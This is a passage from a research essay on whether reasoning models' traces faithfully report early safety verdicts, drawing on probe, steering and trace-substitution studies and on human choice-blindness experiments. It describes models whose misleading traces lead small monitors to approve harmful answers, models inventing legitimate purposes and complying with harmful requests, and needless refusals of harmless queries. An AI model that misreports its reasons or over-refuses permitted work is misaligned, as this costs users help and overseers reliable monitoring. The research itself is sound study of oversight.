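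High information doesn't show that the reasoning determined the outcome either. Anwar and colleagues note that a post-hoc explanation can also be informative. If a model commits to a choice in its first sentence and defends it in the next ten, the whole trace predicts the outcome, but only the first sentence affected it.

A model that has already decided to refuse by the end of the prompt and a model that reasons its way to a refusal every time could produce identical transcripts, so a researcher has to change the trace to tell them apart. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three conditions for a faithful trace. The trace should be enough to predict the answer, the prompt should add almost nothing once the trace is known, and changing the trace should change the answer. Transcripts can provide evidence on whether the trace predicts the answer, but they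 can't show whether the answer depends on the trace. If a researcher replaces the trace with one leading to the conclusion that the request is harmless, only the model that relies on its reasoning should change its verdict.

Whether changing a trace changes the answer depends on the kind of change. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* first replaced each trace with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need their traces. The paper then substituted traces containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, more than half of the answers changed in every model. The second test measures whether text can override a verdict the model may already have, which is a separate question from whether the model needs the trace.

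Neither change shows whether the reasons in a trace are the ones that led to the verdict. To test that, researchers have to change the supposed reason in the prompt and see whether the verdict also changes.

### What the monitor loses

After an early verdict, a model may write no reasoning trace, a trace that accurately reports the reasons for its decision, or a trace that gives false reasons.

PreSafe's refusals have no reasoning trace, which makes mistaken refusals harder to diagnose. Suppose a model refuses questions about a common medicine because the medicine's name resembles that of an illegal drug. The developers would see only a standard refusal and would have to compare many refused requests to find the pattern.

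A true report of what caused the verdict is much less of a problem than a false one. It would mention the illegal drug, and the developers could correct the mistake. Even a report that leaves out some of the causes can help a monitor. However, because the trace does not affect the verdict, correcting the reasoning partway through cannot prevent a bad decision. Someone would have to block or replace the answer.

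A monitor can do worse with a trace that gives false grounds than with no trace. In a refusal, false grounds lead developers to the wrong problem, as when the SafePath variant in the earlier example refused to convert a currency and cited a rule against financial advice. In a harmful answer, they can lead the monitor to approve it. Howe and Carroll asked a small monitor, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, whether answers followed the written principles. They counted the violations it caught from the answer alone but approved when it also saw the trace, and this count rose during training in every setting. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases, but developers often use small monitors because they are cheap and fast.

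Howe and Carroll point out that a misleading trace can still be faithful. They call reasoning motivated if it overstates the reasons for a conclusion chosen in advance and understates the reasons against it. If the model did reason this way, the trace accurately records a bad argument. A monitor therefore has to judge whether the argument is sound as well as whether the trace is faithful.

### When an early verdict may do no harm

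*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* accepts that an early signal is not a failure in itself, because the right decision is sometimes obvious from the prompt. Results outside safety fit this view. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probes predicted the answers much less well for logic puzzles, where reasoning generally helped most, than for questions about acceptable social behavior, where it barely helped. If refusals work the same way, early verdicts would be common for the bomb request and rarer for the self-harm question. But the harmful prompts in the safety study came from its harder benchmarks, and the signal was still strong, so obvious requests are unlikely to explain all of it.

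An early signal may also be only a leaning that the model can revise. For example, probes predicted the anachronism answers almost perfectly before the trace, with AUROCs of at least 0.988, yet a misleading trace changed more than half of those answers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes the same possibility in refusals, where the signal can collapse just before the answer.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* offers evidence that such revisions are rare. The researchers cut traces short at several points, drew eight final responses from each shortened trace, and scored the disagreement between them as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. An even split scores 1, and a 95-to-5 split scores 0.19. With only the first fifth of the trace, the average disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model. The model may still have made the decision during that first fifth rather than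 at the prompt. The study describes the traces as largely post-hoc rationalization, but this measurement shows only how soon the outcome settles, not whether the reasons given are false.

The best argument for an early verdict is that it can stop a model from reasoning its way into causing harm. If the trace affects the outcome, bad reasons can change it as well as good ones. The models that Yong and Bach studied sometimes noted that a request was harmful, then invented a legitimate purpose for it and complied. When a user asks for help building a bomb, it is better if nothing the model writes in its trace can reverse its refusal.

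According to this defense, the trace does lose its influence, but the loss is worth it. That is reasonable when the verdict is right, but when it is wrong, as in PreSafe's refusals of ordinary harmless queries, the model also loses a chance to correct itself.

### Observations that would decide the matter

The argument makes predictions that researchers can test by comparing a model before and after it learns to decide early.

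| Experiment | Would count for the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the activations over the prompt | Training makes the outcome easier to predict, even for borderline requests | Prediction improves only for obvious requests, or not at all |
| Remove the trace or substitute a contrary one | The verdict stays the same where it used to change | The verdict still changes with the trace |
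| Remove from the prompt the reason that the trace cites | The verdict stays the same | The verdict changes |
| Steer the model towards the opposite verdict before it writes | The trace offers new reasons for the new verdict | The trace returns to the original reasons and verdict |
| Let a monitor read the trace as well as the prompt and answer | The monitor misses more harmful answers | The monitor catches more of them |

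Researchers can use probes and altered traces to test whether the decision came early. To test whether the trace misreports the reason for that decision, they can remove the cited reason from the prompt and see if the model still refuses. But a model may have several sufficient reasons for refusing. If a request for a bomb also mentions a stolen credit card, the model should still refuse when the card is removed, so researchers would need prompts that contain only one reason to refuse.

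*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) partly supports the argument. A simple probe on a model's activations during the trace predicted whether the final answer would be unsafe better than did people, large language models and text classifiers that read the trace. The probe worked well even on early parts of the trace. The activations held information that these readers could not get from the words. We would expect this if the model had decided early and then written a misleading justification, but also if the trace were honest but vague.

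## Human experiments on explaining decisions already made

Psychologists have studied for decades how people explain choices they have already made. In some experiments, researchers control the cause of a choice and compare it with the reasons people give, which shows whether the explanations are true. In other experiments, researchers ask one group to commit to a position before thinking an issue through and another group to think first. These commitment experiments are more relevant to early verdicts because they vary whether the decision comes before the reasoning.

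### False reasons for real choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a shop was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. A similar test with four different nightgowns and 378 people also showed a preference for the right.

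In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Some pairs served as hidden cues. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. A student whose mother uses Tide has a reason to think of it, so this explanation may be incomplete rather than false. A reasoning trace can be incomplete in the same way when it omits a hint that influenced the answer partly by shaping the trace.

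Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out a likely cause from general beliefs about why people do things, not by observing the actual cause. Their explanations should therefore be right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In a 1931 experiment that fits this account, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped no one, and all of them said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

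These results do not show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add, though, that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew what caused their decision, not whether they knew how they went about making it. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the pairs and finding the last one finer, without knowing why it seemed finer.

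There is also good evidence that people can explain some choices accurately. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. In two of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between homes to rent that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. For choices between movies, it was 0.57. People were less accurate about their method, such as whether they had used a shortcut like looking at only one attribute.

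Other participants saw all of a person's choices and were paid to infer the weights accurately. They did worse than the person who had made the choices, which counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that even correct explanations come only from general beliefs. But the attributes in these studies were clearly visible and were plausible reasons for choosing a home, unlike position on a table, which hardly anyone would think of as a cause. Nisbett and Wilson would therefore also have expected accurate reports.

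### Explaining a choice one did not make

Michael Gazzaniga studied split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech, so an experimenter can show a picture only to the right half and then ask the patient to explain the resulting action. In the best-known case, a patient's right half was shown a snowy scene and his left half a chicken's claw. His left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a shovel. His left half hadn't seen the snow, and he explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga's hypothesis, as NEJM Clinician summarizes it, is that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons. Cases like this show that people can explain an action without knowing its cause, but studies of a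 handful of patients don't measure how often other people do so.

Healthy people will also defend a choice they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who later claimed to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

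Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones. Some people who accepted a swapped photograph cited features that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others still described their original choice. One praised the woman's smile, although the woman in the substituted photograph was not smiling.

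Many later experiments have replicated choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) lists some with consumer products and moral opinions. Researchers disagree about whether participants know their choices were swapped. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They tested 64 people on a computer, swapped eight of each person's choices and measured their pupil size, because pupils widen with surprise.

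In the first experiment, which used color photographs, 10 of 41 people objected to the first swap, but 31 could identify it after the researchers told them about the swaps. People's pupils widened after swaps even when they did not object. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

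The second experiment used black-and-white faces, which makes it more like the original, and people could later identify only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. Their pupils also widened at the other unreported swaps, but surprise need not mean that they could have said what was wrong. Some people who show choice blindness therefore seem not to notice the swap, while others notice and go along with it. Both groups give false explanations, so people can give false reasons even when they have the information needed to give true ones.

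### A moral verdict without reasons

A refusal is closer to a moral judgment than to a preference for a face. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy (2000) told participants about two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, who have consensual sex once, using contraception. They wrote the story so that nobody is harmed, and an interviewer then challenged each reason participants gave for condemning the pair. According to Stanley and colleagues (2019), 20% of participants approved at first, and only 32% approved after the rest had failed to justify their disapproval. When people keep a moral judgment they cannot defend, Haidt calls it moral dumbfounding.

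Haidt and Bjorklund later described an unpublished experiment in which half the participants had to do an attention task at the same time. *lecture 03 handout*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, quotes them as saying that the distraction made dumbfounding more common but did not change people's judgments. If that result is sound, the judgments did not depend on careful reasoning.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubt that dumbfounding is common. Readers may not believe that the siblings' behavior could be as harmless as the story stipulates, so they may still have a reason to disapprove that the interviewer's arguments don't address. Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no supporting reason and found 14, only three of whom disapproved. Stanley and colleagues point out that researchers have found similar effects with other taboos,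 such as eating a pet dog, so the evidence does not rest on a single story. But readers could doubt those stories too, or think that an act was wrong because it risked harm, even if no harm followed.

Dumbfounding, in which someone still disapproves of an act while admitting they have no reason, would be evidence of an early verdict but not of a false explanation, because the person is honest about lacking a reason. Similarly, if a reasoning model refused a request and wrote in its trace that it could not say why, the trace would be unhelpful to a monitor but would not mislead it.

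### Committing before thinking

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested directly whether committing to a position changes the reasoning that follows. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Half the groups wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policy, and the other half did so afterwards.

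The researchers also varied whether participants expected to defend their views. They promised some complete anonymity and told the others they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown to them. Everyone learned this before rating anything, so the experiment varied when participants committed to their views but not when they learned whether they would have to defend them.

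Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A text that considers only one side gets 1. A text that recognizes good points on both sides without connecting them gets 3, and one that explains how they bear on each other gets 5. The averages were:

| Order | Anonymous | Unknown audience | Liberal audience | Conservative audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, then rating | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
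| Rating, then thoughts | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

Some participants expected to face someone whose views they did not know. Those who thought before taking a stand produced the most complex reasoning in the experiment, while those who took a stand first produced some of the simplest. Tetlock and colleagues explain that people who have not yet taken a stand try to anticipate objections, whereas people who have already committed look for reasons why they are right.

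Commitment made no difference to complexity when people were anonymous, although the researchers had predicted a small effect from a private wish to be consistent. But it may have led people to list more support for their side even when nobody was going to question them. Most participants held liberal views, and those who committed first listed an average of 2.16 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.72 for the others. In the anonymous groups, the average rose from 1.75 to 2.26 with commitment. All the differences are modest, and every average is near the bottom of the complexity scale, so the results do not show that thinking first made people impartial.

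The timing of accountability also matters. *Accountability*, Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's earlier work, describes a study that used evidence from a murder trial. Learning that they would have to justify themselves improved people's handling of the evidence only if they learned this before seeing the evidence.

Tetlock's participants thought about familiar political issues, so many probably had opinions before they arrived. The experiment varied when participants stated a view but could not control when they formed it. Similarly, a model may have reached a verdict well before writing it at the end of a reasoning trace.

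### Weighing evidence after a choice

Experiments with numbers and moving dots avoid this problem because people have no prior opinions about them. Bronfman and colleagues (*Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, 2015) showed people eight numbers in quick succession. In some trials, participants then judged whether the average was above or below 50. In others, they only pressed the space bar. They then saw eight more numbers and estimated the average of all sixteen. After making a judgment, people gave less weight to the later numbers and estimated the average less accurately. In a second experiment, with visual evidence, making a choice left people less likely to revise it.

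Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, asked whether people discount all later evidence equally. Ten participants watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it was drifting clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference line. They then watched a second cloud and estimated the average direction of the two. The researchers modeled each estimate $y$ as

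$$y = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two directions as the participant perceived them, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights the participant gave them, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. They fitted the weights separately for trials in which the second cloud agreed with the participant's first judgment and trials in which it did not.

Participants gave the second cloud more weight when it agreed with their first judgment. As an illustration with invented weights, suppose the first cloud drifts 10 degrees clockwise and a participant correctly judges it to be clockwise. If the second cloud drifts 20 degrees clockwise, the true average is 15 degrees clockwise, but weights of 0.5 for the first cloud and 0.6 for the second give an estimate of 17 degrees. If the second cloud drifts 20 degrees counterclockwise instead, the true average is 5 degrees counterclockwise, but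 reducing its weight to 0.4 gives an estimate of 3 degrees counterclockwise. Both estimates are 2 degrees too far clockwise, the direction of the first judgment.

The bias depended more on how participants judged the first cloud of dots than on its true direction. Talluri and colleagues' model fitted the data less well when they defined agreement by the true direction instead of the participant's judgment. They found the same bias when they reanalyzed the results of 21 people from Bronfman's number experiment.

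Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed both sets of data in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*. They confirmed that people became less sensitive to later evidence after a judgment but not after a plain button press, which rules out the act of responding as the cause. This is not a new replication, because it reused data from the two earlier studies.

Other experiments also found the bias, but under narrower conditions. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020) found that people favored evidence for their earlier choice when they were highly confident in it. The task was again a simple visual one with little emotional content, so the bias does not require a reputation to protect, though a wish to look consistent might add to it. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022), people who could decide what to look at spent more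 time on the option they had already chosen, and so often kept a wrong answer. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. This is hard to reconcile with Talluri's result, because the experimenter also controlled the dots in that study, so the size of the bias probably depends on details of the task.

*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (2025), a study of brain recordings, suggests that the bias arises because judgments made after a choice draw selectively on the brain's record of later evidence. The researchers found no sign that the choice made the record itself less accurate.

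No participant in the experiments with dots or numbers was asked to give reasons. The experiments show that a choice can change how a person uses later evidence, but not whether the person would then explain the final judgment correctly.

### Whether the findings carry over to models

The speaking half of a split-brain patient's brain has no access to the snowy scene that prompted the choice of a shovel, but any activations that carry a reasoning model's verdict remain available while it writes its trace. Treating the trace as equivalent to the patient's explanation of the shovel is therefore misleading.

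But access does not guarantee an honest report. Grassi's participants often knew that they were explaining the wrong picture. A model may also fail to use what it has already written, as the SafeKey experiments showed. Activations that carry a verdict may also not preserve its cause. If a harmless word pushes a model towards refusal, the activations after that word might register danger without recording that the word was responsible. The model would then be in much the same position as the shoppers with the stockings. Steering puts a model in a similar position, because the vector that researchers add influences the model but appears nowhere in the prompt.

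The comparison is even weaker for motives. Tetlock's participants simplified their reasoning after a commitment when they expected to defend it to another person. People want others to think them competent and consistent. A transformer's design gives it no reputation to protect, so it will defend an earlier verdict only if training has taught it to. It could learn this from human writing, which is full of people defending positions they have already taken, or from developers selecting or rewarding traces that agree with the verdict. Howe and Carroll's models learned to twist written principles in favor of what training had rewarded, so behavior that looks like human self-justification can develop without any concern for reputation.

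The order of events also differs. The shoppers and the people who judged faces gave their reasons after announcing their choices, so the reasons could not have produced the choices. A model writes its trace before its answer, and the trace can still change that answer. Findings about people who explain past choices apply to a model only if it has settled on a verdict before writing the trace. That is the point in dispute, so the findings cannot be used to show it.

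The experiments on later evidence are also an imperfect match, because a model usually has the whole request before it starts to reason, and what comes later is mostly text it writes itself. The nearest human case is therefore the experiment in which people chose what to look at and favored the option they had already picked. A model with an early verdict might write down only the considerations on one side. For the question about triggering thoughts of self-harm, a trace might discuss the bully and never mention the teacher, though every sentence in it could be true. To look for this, researchers could score traces for complexity and balance, as Tetlock and colleagues scored their participants' notes, and compare the scores from before and after a model learns to decide early.

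Nisbett and Wilson's account of explanation may be the most useful idea to apply to language models, because it requires only that the explainer know which reasons usually go with which decisions, and a language model learns a great deal about that from human text. The explainer needs no motive or divided brain. The account supports the earlier expectation that a trace is more likely to be false when a refusal has an unusual cause, because the model would probably give a conventional safety reason anyway.

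This remains a hypothesis about models. We cannot estimate how often a model's trace is false from the 13% of swaps that people noticed, or from the fact that no shopper mentioned position. Models are much easier to test than people. A researcher can remove one word from a prompt and run the same model on it a thousand times, but Nisbett and Wilson could not rearrange the stockings and have the same shopper choose again with no memory of the first visit.

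## Reading and shifting decisions in a model's activations

With an open language model, researchers can also look for the decision itself, using probes to read the activations and steering to alter them.

### Training and testing a probe

The probe in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* is one of the simplest. The researchers gave five small chat models 500 yes-or-no questions from each of four tasks and recorded the activations at the last token before the trace. They then computed a "yes" direction $w$ in the same way as a steering vector, by subtracting the average activations before a "no" answer from the average before a "yes". For a new question with activations $x$, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$:

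$$s = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

A higher score means the activations point more in the "yes" direction. The researchers tested each probe on 500 other questions, because a probe can pick up accidental features of its training examples. They also shuffled the answer options, so that "yes" was sometimes option A and sometimes option B. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by predicting the letter.

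| Task | Example | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Social behavior | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | Could a soldier at Iwo Jima speak into an iPhone? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logic | Given the order of three books, is the black one leftmost? | 0.688–0.878 |

These scores come from each model's best layer, so they are slightly inflated. Scores for GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model tested, were considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where they still exceeded 0.9.

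Esakkiraja and colleagues found a strong early signal of a different kind of choice in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They tested each model on two sets of requests that required it to decide whether to call a software tool. Before the first token of the trace, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three. It dropped about 5% of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, so some choices may have changed during the trace.

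### When the outcome becomes readable

The difficulty of the question matters a great deal. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of graduate-level scientific reasoning.

A probe that read a single token did no better than chance at most points in these long traces. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and bases its prediction on the weighted average. They trained it on traces cut off at random points, so that it could predict the final answer from any point. They compared it with interrupting the model to make it answer immediately, and with having a second language model read the partial trace and say which option,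 if any, the first model had settled on.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the reader of the trace caught up only later. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the reader's accuracy changed than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

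In 215 of 522 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer from start to finish. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". The trace didn't show how sure the model was, but that doesn't make its reasons for the answer false. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may also check the alternatives.

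Other traces recorded a real change. On a question about Python, the probe was 90% confident of an answer that would be right for Python 2. The model then corrected the version to Python 3, and the trace and the probe both switched answers. More generally, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realization less than half as often per step in traces where the probe was confident throughout as in the others. These passages therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither the change in the activations nor the passage expressing it consistently came first, so they could not tell which led to the other.

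For harmful requests, the outcome also becomes easier to read as the trace goes on. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* tested models that had learned reasoning from mathematics and science examples and had no further safety training. The researchers scored predictions with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted safe answers that really were safe, and recall $R$, the share of safe answers that the method found:

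$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They multiplied the result by 100. The table gives the scores for s1.1-7B, with the probe reading activations from the trace.

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the known rate of safe answers | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Text classifier trained on the traces | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the traces | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
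| Probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a smaller set. Those who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than the others, apparently because they learned to rely on irrelevant features such as trace length. The probe's advantage was smaller in DeepSeek's distilled models. In the 8B model, the probe's F1 score was 58.0, against 52.4 for the best text method, but a text method did better on a second measure that does not depend on a single cutoff.

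The probe's F1 score rose steadily as it was given more of each trace, from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. If these models had always settled on a verdict while reading the prompt, a good probe should have done about as well without the trace as with all of it. Some information about the outcome was present early, but much of it appeared only as the model wrote.

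In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that a probe could reliably predict a model's decision only at the end of its reasoning trace. They had Qwen3-8B follow conversations between several people and decide at a given moment whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The probe's AUROC was 0.664 before the trace, stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, and jumped to 0.976 at the end.

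They also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately, without a trace. In this version, the same kind of probe reached 0.997 at the prompt. That makes it less likely that the probe missed an early decision in the reasoning version because it was too weak. The result also suggests that training a model to decide directly can put the decision into the activations over the prompt, as PreSafe is meant to do. But they probed this version with reasoning switched off, so the result does not show what a trace written after such a decision would look like.

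The jump at the end may occur simply because the trace has stated the decision in words by then and the probe is reading those words. Mendi and Bent warn of this problem with their probes for the model's reasons, and it could apply to the decision as well. They also sampled only four points in the trace, so they could not locate the change precisely within the last quarter.

### Why readable does not mean decided

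Some features of a prompt predict the outcome whether or not the model has decided anything. If a model refuses most requests that mention bombs, a probe that detects talk of bombs will predict refusals well, even if the model doesn't decide until halfway through its trace. Researchers can find out how much of a probe's success comes from such features by training a separate classifier on the words of the prompt alone.

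Mendi and Bent did this with a classifier that weights each word by how often it appears in a prompt and how rare it is in other prompts. Its AUROC was 0.631, only slightly below the probe's 0.664 before the trace. They also tested the probe within each type of conversation, because many of the moments for speaking and for silence came from different sources, which the probe might have learned to tell apart. These tests used short reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, there was still a modest early signal that the words could not explain.

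The other probe studies make different comparisons. The text classifiers in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* read the trace as well as the prompt. Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with forced answers and with a reader of the trace. Neither *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report a baseline that uses only the prompt's text.

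The omission matters for the tool study. Some prompts in its first test may offer no tools, which would make it obvious that the model won't call one. The second test combines a collection in which the available tools don't fit the request with another in which they do, so a probe could score well by recognizing the collection or the mismatch. The same doubt applies to refusals, where *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found a strong signal at the first token of the trace.

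Even a probe that predicts clearly better than the prompt's words do may be detecting the model's understanding of a situation before the model has made its decision. Mendi and Bent trained another probe to identify which of five kinds of help a conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. It was right about half the time before the trace and about a third of the time at the end, compared with a fifth for random guessing. The model apparently recognized the kind of situation early and only later decided whether to speak. Similarly, the medical model described earlier could register that a request was dangerous and still fulfil it.

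*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* accepts a version of this point. The words that its probe directions made more likely tended to name general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The paper argues that such a concept can be called a "pre-committed answer" when it is enough to settle the question. That is reasonable for anachronisms, since the question asks whether a scene is impossible. For a harmful request, the equivalent concept would be "dangerous", which settles the model's decision only if the model always refuses dangerous requests.

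*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe placed inside the trace, just before the model mentions option B, may detect only that the model is about to write "B", perhaps to reject it. The paper recommends training a second probe to predict the next option the model will mention, then checking that the final answer is still readable after accounting for that prediction. When a probe fails, the decision may still be present in a form the probe can't read, so the paper also recommends checking that the method can find a planted signal before concluding that there is no decision.

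### Predicting rationalization from a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to predict rationalization. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking the supposedly correct choice. They called a model's reasoning motivated if it chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, aligned if it chose that option with or without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer despite the hint. They used only traces that did not mention the hint.

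Probes applied before the trace began distinguished motivated cases from all others with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82. On the harder task of separating motivated cases from aligned ones, where the final answer gives no clue, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano after it had read the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano.

An early signal of motivated reasoning may reflect something other than a decision to follow the hint. A model is probably easier to sway when it is uncertain of the answer, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting uncertainty. It could separate motivated cases from aligned ones by detecting whether the hint disagreed with the answer the model would have given without it. Both signals would be useful warnings to a monitor, but the model might still decide during the trace whether to follow the hint.

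Another of their probes tried to identify which option the hint favored. On MMLU questions with an expert's hint, the probe for one layer of Qwen-3-8B was right 99% of the time at the start of the trace, close to the 25% chance rate in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, the hint could also be read with high accuracy at the end when the model did not follow it.

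### Following a safety signal after a false step

To see whether a model takes up what its trace contains, researchers can insert a sentence and watch the activations that follow. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-4B in the role of a music assistant that receives requests for playlists. They computed a safety direction $v$ by subtracting the average activations for safe requests from those for unsafe ones. For each step $s$ of the trace, they averaged the activations over its tokens into $h_s$ and measured how closely these pointed in the safety direction:

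$$\alpha_s = \cos(h_s, v)$$

The researchers call the resulting series of values a Concept Walk. Halfway through each trace, they inserted a false step stating that the request broke the rules and that the model should not answer. They called a case hard if the false step changed the outcome and easy if it did not.

When a user asked for classic rock songs, the false step raised the safety signal for many steps, and the model refused. When another user asked for a playlist for a bar crawl, the signal rose only briefly, and the model made the playlist. Li and colleagues found the same difference between hard and easy cases on average. They conclude that the trace is part of the computation in hard cases but has little effect on the decision in easy ones.

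The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. After the false step in the bar-crawl trace, the model wrote that a playlist was a common request and that it was safe to proceed. That sentence may have brought the model back to its original course. A careful reasoner should also reject a false statement, so an easy case could involve real reasoning.

The difference between the groups also comes partly from how Li and colleagues sorted the cases. They sorted by whether the errors changed the outcome, and a changed outcome should itself affect the activations. The safety direction may partly represent refusal as well as danger. The clearest results come from harmless requests, since few unsafe ones remained in the hard group. These results show that text in the reasoning trace can cause a model to refuse needlessly, but they provide less evidence about requests it should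 refuse.

### Steering a model to the opposite answer

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the researchers also took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered its activations along the probe direction, towards the wrong answer. A strong enough push in any direction can damage a model, and a damaged model that guesses will change about half its yes-or-no answers. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe direction.

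The probe direction changed more answers than the random vectors in all 20 combinations of model and task. The gap was largest in the two biggest chat models, which were fairly resistant to the random vectors. But steering by this method had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, even on anachronisms, where the probe had predicted the model's answers well from an early signal.

GPT-5-mini then judged the traces in which a chat model had changed to the wrong answer. A random sample of 200 judgments divided as follows.

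| Judgment | Number of traces |
|---|---|
| False premises, and the answer follows from them | 47 |
| True premises, but the answer does not follow | 40 |
| False premises, and the answer does not follow either | 108 |
| True premises and a sound conclusion (presumably a misjudgment) | 5 |

One trace of the first kind answered a question in which Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and concluded that Ada could have won. In a trace of the second kind, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged that same statement implausible.

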